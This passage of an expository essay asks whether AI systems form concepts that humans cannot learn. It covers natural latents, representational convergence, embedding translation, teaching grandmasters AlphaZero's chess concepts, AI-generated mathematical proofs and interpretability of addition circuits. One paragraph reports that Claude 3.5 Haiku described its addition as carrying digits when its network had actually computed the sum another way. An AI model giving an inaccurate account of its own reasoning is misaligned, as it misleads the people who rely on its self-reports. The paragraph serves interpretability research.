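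| On-off units | States | Properties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |

If people describe these properties in up to 100 characters, using an alphabet of 100 symbols, they can write about 10²⁰⁰ different strings. Even if every string described a different property, people could describe fewer than one in 10¹⁰⁸ of the properties of ten units.

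Longer descriptions would close this gap. Anyone can specify a property of ten units by marking each of their 1,024 states "in" or "out", and an efficient code would fit the marks into 155 characters. But for 100 units, the same method would take about 2 × 10²⁹ characters. Pierucci and colleagues conclude that every property of a real network has a description, because the network has finitely many states, but that most descriptions are too long to use.

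If activations could take any value on a continuous scale, there would be infinitely many states, and some properties would have no finite description. The proof goes back to the mathematician Georg Cantor. One can list every property that has a finite description, starting with the shortest descriptions. One can then define a new property using an endless sequence of distinct states. It includes the first state if and only if the first property on the list excludes it, the second state if and only if the second property excludes it, and so on. The new property disagrees with every property on the list about at least one state, so it is not on the list and has no finite description.

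### Why the count proves little

A panel of ten light switches also has about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ properties, and nobody thinks it has concepts that people lack. Any ten neurons in a human brain have the same number of properties, if each is either firing or at rest. If the count alone were enough to show that machines have thoughts people cannot describe, it would also show that people have such thoughts.

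However, nearly all of these properties are arbitrary collections of states, as Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge. They call something in a model a representation only if it reliably tracks some regularity and affects what the model computes. They consider which distinctions meet this standard an empirical question, and propose experiments to look for any that people cannot interpret.

A model also uses far fewer distinctions than it could. If it used a billion, people could give each one its own five-character name. As "gloobish" showed, naming a distinction doesn't explain it, but people would not run out of names. If they could not understand one of the billion, the reason would have to be something about that particular distinction, which can't be learned from the total number.

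Pierucci and colleagues give a more concrete example, which has a similar weakness. Suppose a model represents love by one list of numbers and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of mathematical proof, by another. Averaging the two lists gives a point halfway between them. People have words for what lies between love and hate, such as "ambivalence", but no word for this point. However, one can average any two lists of numbers, and as Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge, the halfway point matters only if it plays a part in the model's computation.

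Pierucci and colleagues argue that most methods for looking inside language models start from a concept people already have and check whether the model represents it. Such methods would find members of H even if X were enormous, so the fact that researchers have mostly found familiar concepts so far is not a good reason to infer that X is small. This argument is not evidence that X is large, however, and Pierucci and colleagues also expect H to be substantial, because language models learn mostly from text that people wrote.

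### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when two reasoners can be sure that a concept will translate between them. They start from Quine's point that two theories can make the same predictions and still work quite differently inside. Their reasoners, Alice and Bob, observe the same things and explain them with hidden quantities called latents.

For example, suppose a coin lands heads with some unknown probability, called its bias. If 700 of the first 1,000 flips are heads, one should expect roughly 700 heads in the next 1,000. The bias is a latent that explains why the two batches resemble each other.

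Wentworth and Lorell call a latent, Λ, natural if it meets two conditions. The two parts of what Alice and Bob observe are X₁ and X₂.

- **Mediation:** for someone who knows the latent, either part gives no further information about the other. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to work out the latent. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

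The coin's bias meets the two conditions better than other candidates do. It meets the first condition exactly, because someone who knows that the bias is 0.7 learns nothing about the second batch by looking at the first. It meets the second condition approximately, because an estimate from 1,000 flips is usually within about 0.03 of the true bias.

| Candidate | Does it explain why the batches are alike? | Can one work it out from either batch? |
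|---|---|---|
| The coin's bias | yes | approximately |
| Every result in the first batch | yes | only from the first batch |
| Which side the coin favours | only partly | nearly always |
| The year on the coin | no | no |

The second candidate passes the first test trivially, because someone who knows all the results in the first batch has nothing more to learn from it. The third fails the test because "mostly heads" could mean 550 heads or 950, so the first batch would still help predict the second.

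Wentworth and Lorell prove that Bob's latent determines Alice's if Alice's is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation. The proof also assumes that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe and divide their observations into the same two parts. Because of mediation, any information the two parts share has to pass through Bob's latent. Each part alone reveals the value of Alice's latent, so the parts share that information, and Bob's latent must contain it. If Bob's latent is natural too, each latent determines the other.

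Only natural latents have this guarantee. If the first batch of flips does not determine Alice's latent, Bob could use the full results of that batch as his latent, since they satisfy mediation, and his latent would not determine hers.

### How much error the theorem allows

Few real concepts would meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. They measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip.

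Suppose Alice notes only which side came up more often in the first batch, while Bob thinks in terms of the bias. Every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. Alice's answer would nearly always be the same if she used the second batch. The batches are likely to disagree only if the bias is close to a half, say between 0.47 and 0.53, as it is for about 6 per cent of coins. For these coins, her answer is almost equally likely to be heads or tails, so it has close to one bit of uncertainty. The average uncertainty over all coins should therefore be about 0.06 bits, and an exact calculation gives 0.058.

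The theorem guarantees that the remaining uncertainty about Alice's answer, for someone who knows the bias, is at most twice this figure, or about 0.12 bits. Someone who did not know the bias would have a full bit of uncertainty. Bob's concept therefore almost settles Alice's, although hers is much cruder. (Alice's latent needs to satisfy only redundancy for this result.)

### Concepts that fail the conditions

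Whether a concept is a natural latent can depend on what Alice and Bob observe. If each batch were a single flip, the bias would still satisfy mediation, but it would not be a natural latent, because one flip reveals very little about the bias.

Sometimes no natural latent exists. For example, tall mothers tend to have tall daughters, but no single quantity can be worked out from either one's height alone and also explain the whole connection. Genes and diet explain much of it, but they can't be worked out from a person's height.

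Other concepts require the right observations. A goat's head and its hind legs each show that it is a goat, but neither shows that it is "gorv", meaning that it belongs to the herder's household. An interpreter might instead compare what the herder did with the goats in spring and in autumn, since either season could reveal which ones were gorv.

The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities at or above the human level, would be unlikely to replace our concepts of ordinary objects such as dogs. There may be no better way to identify a dog than by the features people already use. The essay argues that new concepts in physics and mathematics are very likely, since people have repeatedly replaced their own concepts in those fields. It also predicts that a machine would invent concepts for particular purposes, as people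 invented "pawn" for chess.

Wentworth and Lorell's conditions divide concepts differently. Temperature is a theoretical concept, but it is one of their main examples of a natural latent. In a gas at equilibrium, any small region reveals the temperature, and someone who knows the temperature can learn almost nothing more about one region from a distant one. "Pawn" could also meet the conditions. Someone who knew nothing about chess could learn how pawns move from the records of a hundred games, or from those of a different hundred. Under these conditions, a machine's concept could be a natural latent even if it were entirely new to people.

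### What the theorem does not guarantee

The theorem works in one direction at a time. If Alice is a person with a natural concept and Bob is a machine, the machine's latent must determine hers, but it could also contain much that she has never thought of. The reverse guarantee, that people's concepts determine the machine's, requires the machine's latent to be natural and people to already have concepts that fully explain how the two parts are connected. The doctors in the town with the early deaths have no such concepts, which is why they needed the program.

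The assumption that both sides make the same predictions is also least likely to hold in the cases that matter most here. A machine that predicts deaths better than any doctor assigns different probabilities than doctors do. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem requires agreement only about the chosen observations, so it might still apply to some of the machine's concepts, but not to the ones that let it predict better than doctors.

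Even when the theorem applies, Bob's latent can determine a concept that Bob doesn't have. If his latent is the complete record of the first batch, it determines the coin's bias almost exactly, though he may never have thought about bias. Similarly, the 100,000 numbers in Lucie's file might determine whether she will repay a loan, even if nobody could work out the answer from them. The theorem doesn't limit how complicated the rule for converting one latent into the other can be. Wentworth and Lorell accept that Alice and Bob would still have to work out which of their words refer to which latents.

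### Do networks converge?

Researchers can measure whether real networks develop matching concepts. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they learn from different kinds of data. They named the hypothesis after Plato, who compared people to prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall, and they likened the pictures and sentences that networks learn from to those shadows.

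They suggest several causes. Fewer representations can do many tasks well than can do one task well, larger networks are more likely to find the best of them, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove convergence for an idealised world, in which every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events produce the same ones. Certain networks learn which observations tend to occur close together. For these networks, the similarity between observations *a* and *b* comes out, apart from a constant, as

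log [ P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*)) ].

If two events occur together four times as often as chance would predict, that ratio is 4 whether the network learns from pictures of the events or from sentences about them.

No picture matches "I believe in the freedom of speech", and no caption records everything in a photograph. Huh and colleagues say their proof does not cover such cases. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) criticises the argument for assuming a perfect match between events and observations. It also separates the claim that networks share a structure from the claim that the structure mirrors reality.

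Huh and colleagues tested the hypothesis by comparing networks' embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network computes for whole inputs such as pictures or sentences. They took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others with the closest embeddings in a vision model. They then counted how many of those ten pictures' captions were also among the ten closest to the original picture's caption in a language model. The score was the average fraction that matched, so a score of 1 would mean that all ten always matched. Better language models scored higher, but the highest score was about 0.16, or an average of between one and two matches out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 counts as strong agreement.

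### Corrections to the measurements

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some similarity measures give large networks higher scores for reasons unrelated to convergence. Larger networks often represent each input as a longer list of numbers, and longer lists look more alike by chance. Researchers also usually report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, such as 960 for networks with 40 and 24 layers, so a high best score is more likely to occur by chance.

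To correct for this, they shuffled the captions so that each picture had a random partner, recalculated the best match many times, and counted only similarity above what random partners would normally produce. They then compared the scores with the language models' capability across 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correction lowered the correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for a global measure, which takes in the whole pattern of similarities, but left it near 0.85 for the overlap between nearest neighbours. They concluded that networks are becoming more alike in which items they place close together, but not in the distances between them, and named this the Aristotelian hypothesis, after Plato's student.

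Even the agreement about neighbours may be fairly coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) points out that in a collection of only 1,024 pictures, a picture's ten nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. When the researchers searched among 15 million instead, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap between two vision models, or between two language models, was still between 0.35 and 0.62. For a photograph of a car, the vision model's nearest neighbour might be another car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make in any pose. When the researchers counted the nearest 1 per cent of the collection as neighbours, the overlap stayed about the same as the collection grew. They also found that recent language models no longer align better with vision models as their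 reasoning test scores rise.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the studies disagree because their tests differ in strictness. An item's ten nearest neighbours must be much closer to it among 15 million items than among 1,024, so at least part of the fall reflects a harder test. They also show that correcting the best match over all layers can itself remove a global trend. When they compared fixed layers, the trend kept its sign, so they consider global convergence an open question. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) found some convergence among networks that learn to predict the same environment, but reports that the networks' design limits it.

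These results support the view that vision and language models share broad categories. They are weaker evidence that the models share fine distinctions, which probably include most of the concepts that people lack.

### Translation without a dictionary

If two networks arrange the same material in the same way, it should be possible to match their embeddings without being told which ones correspond. Similarly, someone with two unlabelled maps of the same towns, one drawn upside down, could usually match the dots by the distances between them. This would fail if the towns stood at the corners of a square, because several matches would fit equally well.

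Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, took a million text embeddings from each of two language models, with no passage in common, and trained a third network to translate between them. The translations had to resemble the target model's own embeddings, roughly match the originals when translated back, and preserve the similarities between passages.

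One test used a pair of models, Granite and GTR, and passages of the same kind, none of which the translator had seen. On a scale where 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated, the two models' own embeddings of the same passage scored −0.03. After translation from Granite to GTR, the score was 0.80. In 99 per cent of cases, the translated embedding was closer to the right passage than to any of the other 8,191 in the test.

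The method was less reliable on unfamiliar material. Translation from GTR to another model, E5, found the right passage 84 per cent of the time in the original test but only 1 per cent with medical records. With CLIP, a model trained partly on images, the success rate ranged from almost zero to 72 per cent. Jha and colleagues assume that both sets of embeddings come from text in the same language.

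Jha and colleagues succeeded without the shared surroundings that Quine's linguist had, or anyone to question, which shows how much one can recover from structure alone. However, both models had learned from human text, so the experiment does not show that the method would work on a system with very different training.

### Agreement between models and human understanding

Two networks could share a distinction that no person understands. Pierucci and colleagues make this point about convergence, and it also applies to translation. Translating GTR's embeddings into Granite's doesn't explain what either set means. Jha and colleagues recovered information from up to 80 per cent of a set of company emails, but they did so by translating the embeddings into those of a model that they could already connect with text, and the emails were originally in English. If two systems shared a concept from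 an unknown science, translating between them would not explain the concept to a person who could interpret neither system.

Matching structure does not determine what the structure represents, either. In Davidson's alternative interpretation, "Rome" refers to a place a hundred miles south of Rome, and every other city's name shifts in the same way. The distances between the named places would stay the same, so comparing distances could not detect the change. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a related objection to the Platonic hypothesis. Without an account of what gives a network's states their content, researchers could mistake a chance correlation for a shared representation of the world.

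There is some evidence that people share the structures on which networks agree. Huh and colleagues examined the similarities between colours that networks learn from text, and those calculated from how often colours occur together in photographs. Both sets of similarities roughly matched human colour perception. But people name colours and often write about them, so agreement is unsurprising here. Huh and colleagues also warn that researchers often try to make AI systems resemble people, which could produce convergence even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

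A better test would be whether volunteers could learn, from examples, a distinction that several networks make and people do not.

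## What people have learned from machines that outperform them

Four chess grandmasters have taken a test close to this one, although the concepts came from a single network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero for ideas that do not appear in human games, and tried to teach them to the grandmasters using only examples. AlphaZero became better at chess than any person by playing against itself, without ever seeing a human game. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports many familiar chess concepts in its activations.

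### Finding concepts in a chess network

AlphaZero's network estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. A search then uses these estimates to explore possible continuations. Schut and colleagues looked at positions where two late versions of the program preferred different moves, since these were likely to involve advanced ideas. For each position, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with others that its search had rejected. They assumed that some concept lay behind the preference, such as gaining space on the board, and that the preferred continuation contained more of it. (If the plan was to avoid something, it would contain less.)

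They then looked for a list of weights, one for each activation in a layer of the network. A position's score is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by its weight. They required positions in the preferred continuation to score at least as high as those in the rejected ones, and favoured lists in which most weights were zero.

Suppose a layer had only three units. Two positions in the preferred continuation produce the activations (2, 5, 1) and (4, 6, 3), and the corresponding positions in a rejected one produce (3, 2, 1) and (4, 1, 7). The weights (0, 1, 0) meet the condition because they give the preferred positions scores of 5 and 6 and the rejected ones scores of 2 and 1. Neither of the other two units would work alone. The layer that Schut and colleagues mainly used has 16,384 units. They call the list of weights a concept vector. It works much like the red light for "gloobish",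 because it picks out positions without showing what they have in common.

Schut and colleagues eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidate vectors by testing whether each one could be taught. Their "student" was an unfinished version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20 per cent of a concept's positions. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on others. With a good concept, fifty passes through a small set of examples brought the student to a level that would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of ordinary training. Students that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less.

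To test for novelty next, Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and 17,184 from human games through the network, and counted the independent directions in which the activations varied. In the main layer, they found 8,269 directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games, although the positions themselves were about equally varied. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its vector more accurately from AlphaZero's directions than from the human ones, which eliminated another 27.1 per cent. Out of every 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 would survive both stages. A concept could pass the novelty test because grandmasters rarely play that way, even if they would understand the idea immediately.

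### Teaching the grandmasters

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, names the four players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom have held world championship titles. Each player worked on three or four concepts, which differed between players. They first tried to find the best move in four puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Puzzles were randomly assigned to come before or after the study session. Nobody told the players what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

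| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved, though by very different amounts. They did better on eight of the thirteen concepts, the same on three and worse on two. If studying made no difference and each of the ten changes was as likely to be a rise as a fall, eight or more would be rises about 5 per cent of the time. Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept because it had so few participants.

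It is also unclear what the players learned. They may have picked up the specific concepts, or they may have realised that the puzzles had strange answers and started looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues think top players are less prone to the second, because they look for unobvious ideas anyway. A control group that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games before taking the same final test could have shown which happened. Schut and colleagues describe a similar control for the student networks, but none for the grandmasters. Student networks trained on one concept also improved on unrelated positions, though by less, so some of the players' improvement was probably general too.

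The scores may also understate what the players learned. In the final session, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but then chose a different one, which counted as a mistake.

### A concept that is hard to put into words

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero's line put the bishop on g5 first, provoking Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated it to e3. The pawn move weakened the shelter around Black's king, which allowed White to give up the queen, usually counted as 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 in total. Without the pawn on h6, White would be losing. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero's line involved pushing a pawn from in front of its own king, which the grandmaster called "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before studying it and two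 of four afterwards.

Chess players already knew each part of these plans, but AlphaZero combined the parts in a surprising way. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term and preventive goals. They admit that this description may be incomplete, and that people may not see exactly what the two puzzles have in common. They add that any English description will make a new concept sound like an old one, because the words already stand for familiar ideas. The grandmaster seems to have used examples to learn a category that nobody can define, as people might learn "gloobish".

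### New words for machine concepts

Such a concept is hard to discuss without a name. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), the last of whom also worked on the AlphaZero study, argue that people should invent new words for the concepts that machines use. In 2017, OpenAI reported that a single unit in one of its networks, which it called the "sentiment neuron", tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a new word, such as "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", to remind researchers that what the unit tracks probably differs from what people mean by sentiment.

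Hewitt and colleagues accept that English may already be able to describe any concept, if the description is long enough. But they argue that people would struggle to communicate if they had to describe a house every time they wanted to mention one, and that they could not form words like "houseboat". A word can also be too precise to be useful, such as a word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one particular table.

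They also show how to add a word to a language model as a new token with its own embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token as input to the model. They write prompts that contain the new word and collect pairs of replies in which one fits the word's intended meaning better. Training then adjusts only the new embedding to make the better replies more likely, so the model responds to prompts without the new word exactly as it did before.

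Hewitt and colleagues taught a model human concepts by making one word that controls how long its replies are and another that makes them more varied. A third word stands for the model's own standard of a good reply, and people can try to work out that standard by reading the replies the word produces. They would again be learning from examples, but they could choose the examples by using the word in any sentence they liked.

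A researcher could also ask the model what the new word means. To test the answer, she could replace the word in her prompts with the model's definition and see whether the replies stayed the same. Even if they did, the definition might not tell people what the word means, because a model can respond to a phrase in ways that no reader would expect.

Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that people can refer to a concept without understanding it, as a doctor can call a river gloobish. They expect new words to be most useful for concepts just beyond what people understand, so it made sense to start with world champions in the chess study.

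### Checked proofs and understood proofs

Chess players have long known that computers' moves are good without knowing why. Since 2026, mathematicians have been in a similar position with proofs. AI systems have settled many famous open problems, and computers confirmed some of the proofs before anyone understood them.

The usual tool for this is Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A person or an AI writes out the theorem and every step of the argument, and a small program called the kernel accepts a step only if the rules of logic allow it. If the kernel accepts the whole proof, the theorem is true. A person still has to confirm that the theorem in Lean is the one mathematicians wanted to prove, as Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) points out.

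A proof in Lean can be very hard to understand, but its content is not alien in Eklund's sense. People devised the kinds of expression that Lean allows and the ways of combining them. Any new concept in the proof must be defined, directly or through other definitions, in terms of ideas people already had. Readers may still be unable to see how thousands of lines work together, like the child who knew every word in the explanation of the checkmate but could not follow it. The model that wrote the proof might also have found it using concepts that the proof does not mention, which would not affect whether the kernel accepts it.

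### The Aaronson–Ambainis proof

In 2008, the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made a conjecture about when quantum computers are much faster than ordinary ones. It implies that for yes-or-no questions about data with no special pattern, an ordinary computer can nearly always find the answer without reading vastly more of the data than a quantum computer would. On 6 November 2026, David Turturean, of the company Physical Superintelligence, posted a 60-page paper, *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026). He explains in it that AI models produced the mathematics, using a system he had built around an unreleased Anthropic model. The kernel of Lean, a program that checks proofs, has checked the main theorem.

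The conjecture concerns formulas that turn a string of bits into a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a quantum computer answers yes. The influence of a bit is the average of the squared change in this number when the bit flips:

Infᵢ(*p*) = average of (*p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* with bit *i* flipped))².

According to the conjecture, at least one bit must have a substantial influence unless the formula is very complicated or its value hardly varies. An ordinary computer can therefore keep reading the most influential remaining bit until it can estimate the quantum computer's answer.

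Four specialists received the proof from the company and published a guide to it, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026), four days after Turturean's paper appeared. The guide divides the argument into four main steps and connects each with earlier work. The argument starts from an existing idea called a fractional certificate. Suppose three people vote and all of them say yes. To be certain that the majority said yes, one has to check two votes, so an ordinary certificate has size 2. A fractional certificate instead gives each vote a weight, and the weights in any set of votes that could change the result must add up to at least 1. Changing the result here takes at least two votes, so a weight of ½ each is enough, and the total is only 1.5.

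Mathematicians already knew that simple formulas have small fractional certificates. The new proof shows that any function with such certificates has an influential bit. Blanc and colleagues believe nobody had proved this even for ordinary certificates. They made the argument easier to follow by accepting a weaker result. Turturean's paper proves that some bit has an influence of at least about V^2.5/*d*⁶, where V measures how much the formula's value varies and *d* is its degree, a measure of how complicated it is. Blanc and colleagues' version gives V⁸/*d*¹², which is much smaller but still enough for the conjecture.

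Another group had spent four months on a different approach, with help from ChatGPT, but could not find an ingredient they needed, which Turturean's paper contained. On the day the guide appeared, Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder (2026) published a proof only a few pages long, in *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework*. They re-proved a special case of the inequality about certificates from scratch and combined it with their own method. This is better evidence of understanding than a summary would be, because they used the idea in an argument that the AI had not written. It is also a harder test than the grandmasters' new puzzles.

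Blanc and colleagues also used AI models in their work, so these cases show what experts can understand with AI help. UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem* reports that Aaronson considers the proof correct but does not fully understand it, even though it settles his own conjecture.

### The Unique Games proof

A month earlier, OpenAI had published AI solutions to 372 problems at once. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns long lists of equations such as *x* − *y* = 3, in a kind of arithmetic where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. According to the conjecture, even when 99 per cent of the equations can be satisfied together, it is extremely hard to find values that satisfy just 1 per cent of them. Lean had accepted the proof, but the day after the release Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that almost none of the proofs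 seemed to have been through a human mind.

The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. Her first reaction was that nobody could read the paper without help from an AI. It relied on earlier results without explaining why they applied, and many of its citations were irrelevant. To find out what a central part of the argument achieved, she had to ask GPT-6 Astra, which put together an answer from claims scattered throughout the paper. Most of her complaints were about the writing, but she also found the main idea bizarre and called the new code used in the proof "alien craziness". In this field, a code is a way of writing out information so repetitively that a few spot checks can reveal mistakes.

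Moshkovitz then spent several weeks studying the proof almost full-time. She worked with other experts, including Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture, and continued to use Astra. By the end of October she had given two talks on it and was describing the new code as "Hadamard with a noise test". The Hadamard code is standard, and a noise test is, roughly, a check on how small random changes affect what someone has written. She had also found parts of the proof that might be useful elsewhere, including a trick for bounding probabilities. The code that had looked alien now had a short description in terms her colleagues knew, but they would still need a long lecture to follow the details.

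The way people choose to publish an AI's proof also affects how hard it is to read. The day before OpenAI's release, Virginia Williams and Josh Alman announced faster methods for two classic computing problems, based on a crucial idea from an Anthropic model. Anthropic had paid them to work through the material and write it up before anyone else saw it. OpenAI's readers had to do that work themselves. They also could not assume that every manuscript was right. Only some of the results came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI withdrew a manuscript on the Hodge conjecture because of a sign error.

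### The legibility problem in science

Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* argues that discoveries in other sciences could become just as hard to follow. AI systems might express their findings in concepts that do not match ours, or write them up for other AI systems to read. The essay distinguishes this problem from that of understanding what happens inside a network, because people might not understand even the results. It compares this to chess, where players trust engines whose moves make no sense to them.

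The AlphaZero study makes the chess comparison less discouraging, because it suggests that experts can learn some of the ideas behind such moves. People also use discoveries they only partly understand. Doctors have prescribed the diabetes drug metformin for decades without fully knowing how it works. But as the essay points out, people found metformin through a long series of their own experiments, and an AI's discovery might come with no such history.

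The number of AI results may be a bigger obstacle than strange concepts. Some of the world's leading experts needed about three weeks to understand the Unique Games proof. At that rate, a single team would take about 21 years to understand all 372 results. Many proofs will be easier and many teams can share the work, but AI systems will also keep producing more. The essay recommends building new archives for AI findings and separate AI systems to explain them. Mathematicians already use language models for such explanations, as Moshkovitz did.

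A scientific concept could be harder to explain than a mathematical one. A new concept in a Lean proof must have a definition, whereas a program that predicts early deaths might rely on a quantity that nobody has defined. Scientists could test the program's predictions by experiment, but they couldn't trace the quantity back to familiar ideas through a chain of definitions.

### Why successes cannot rule out unlearnable content

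Each success proves that people can learn one particular thing. If the new certificate inequality was ever in Pierucci and colleagues' set X, the distinctions for which people have no adequate concepts, it no longer is. But we can infer little from these successes about how much remains in X, because they are not a random sample.

The chess study covered only concepts that a simple list of weights could represent. It then discarded any that a weaker version of AlphaZero could not learn from examples, and these may include the ones people would find hardest. The mathematical results all answered questions people had asked and were written in a language people had designed. Experts also chose which proofs to study, and they would be less likely to write a guide or give a lecture about a proof that nobody could understand.

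Even a random sample of concepts could miss the ones people cannot learn. If 3 per cent of AlphaZero's concepts were impossible for people to learn, a random sample of 100 would have about a 5 per cent chance of including none of those. The grandmasters tried thirteen concepts, and it is not clear that they learned all of them.

Failures are also hard to interpret. One concept involved valuing space on the board more highly than captured pieces. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before studying this concept, and missed it in another afterwards. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept may be difficult and need more examples. A student network had learned it from examples, but the network could go through its examples fifty times, while the grandmaster had only four puzzles to study and limited time. The failure would be much stronger evidence of a human limit if people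 still could not find the moves after studying as many examples as the network had, for as long as they wanted.

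## Translating a network's internal states into words

The grandmasters had to learn AlphaZero's ideas from examples because nobody could state them. With a much smaller network, researchers can sometimes work out the whole method from the numbers inside it. The best-known case is a network that adds using a method not taught in schools.

### Adding by rotation

In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap around as the days of the week do. If Sunday is day 0, Friday is day 5, and four days after Friday is day 5 + 4 = 9. That is 2 more than a full week, so the answer is day 2, Tuesday. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on sums of this kind. The networks first memorised the sums in their training data and only later learned to solve new ones. The researchers then analysed how the trained networks did the calculation.

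They found that the network turns each number into an angle and adds by rotating. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the same two steps, representing each number as a rotation and then combining the rotations. With seven days, each day is a seventh of a full turn, or about 51.4 degrees. Friday is at 257.1 degrees and the number 4 is at 205.7 degrees. Their sum is 462.9 degrees, which is a full turn plus 102.9 degrees, the position of Tuesday.

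The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle instead of the angle itself, and combines them with formulas from trigonometry such as

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* × cos *y* − sin *x* × sin *y*.

Friday's angle has a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of −0.97, and the angle for the number 4 has a cosine of −0.90 and a sine of −0.43. The formula for the cosine of a sum gives 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22, which is the cosine of Tuesday's angle.

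The network then scores every possible answer. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) gives the score for an answer *c* to the sum *a* + *b* as a total of terms of the form cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*), where *p* is the number at which counting starts again (7 for the week) and *k* takes a few whole-number values. The table shows this calculation for Friday plus four days, with *k* equal to 1 and 2.

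| Possible answer | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| Monday | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| Tuesday | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Wednesday | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| Thursday | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| Friday | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| Saturday | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

Tuesday already has the highest score with *k* = 1, but Monday and Wednesday score almost as high. The second term moves each day twice as far round the circle, which separates Tuesday from its neighbours much more clearly.

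Some networks solve the problem differently. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) mentions a second method, called "Pizza" to distinguish it from this "Clock" method, and describes it as unfamiliar but interpretable. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) extends the finding from small networks to language models.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates that the total is roughly 92. A parallel path works out only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 plus 9 is 15. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. People explain the sum this way in the texts the model learned from, but the network had calculated it differently.

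These unfamiliar methods operate on familiar content. The rotating network represents numbers, and Claude represents a rough total and a last digit. Anyone who knows some trigonometry can follow every step in the table. A strange procedure inside an AI system is therefore weak evidence of content that humans cannot interpret, just as a strange map projection was.

However, knowing that the task was addition greatly helped the researchers understand these networks. Nobody knows in advance what the data-mining program's factor is. A language model also does too many things for people to analyze each one by hand, so researchers have built tools that translate activations more or less automatically.

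### Sparse autoencoders

Single units in language models are often hard to interpret because one unit may respond to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to separate these things. During training it learns a very large dictionary of patterns, and it represents each of the model's activations as a combination of a few of them.

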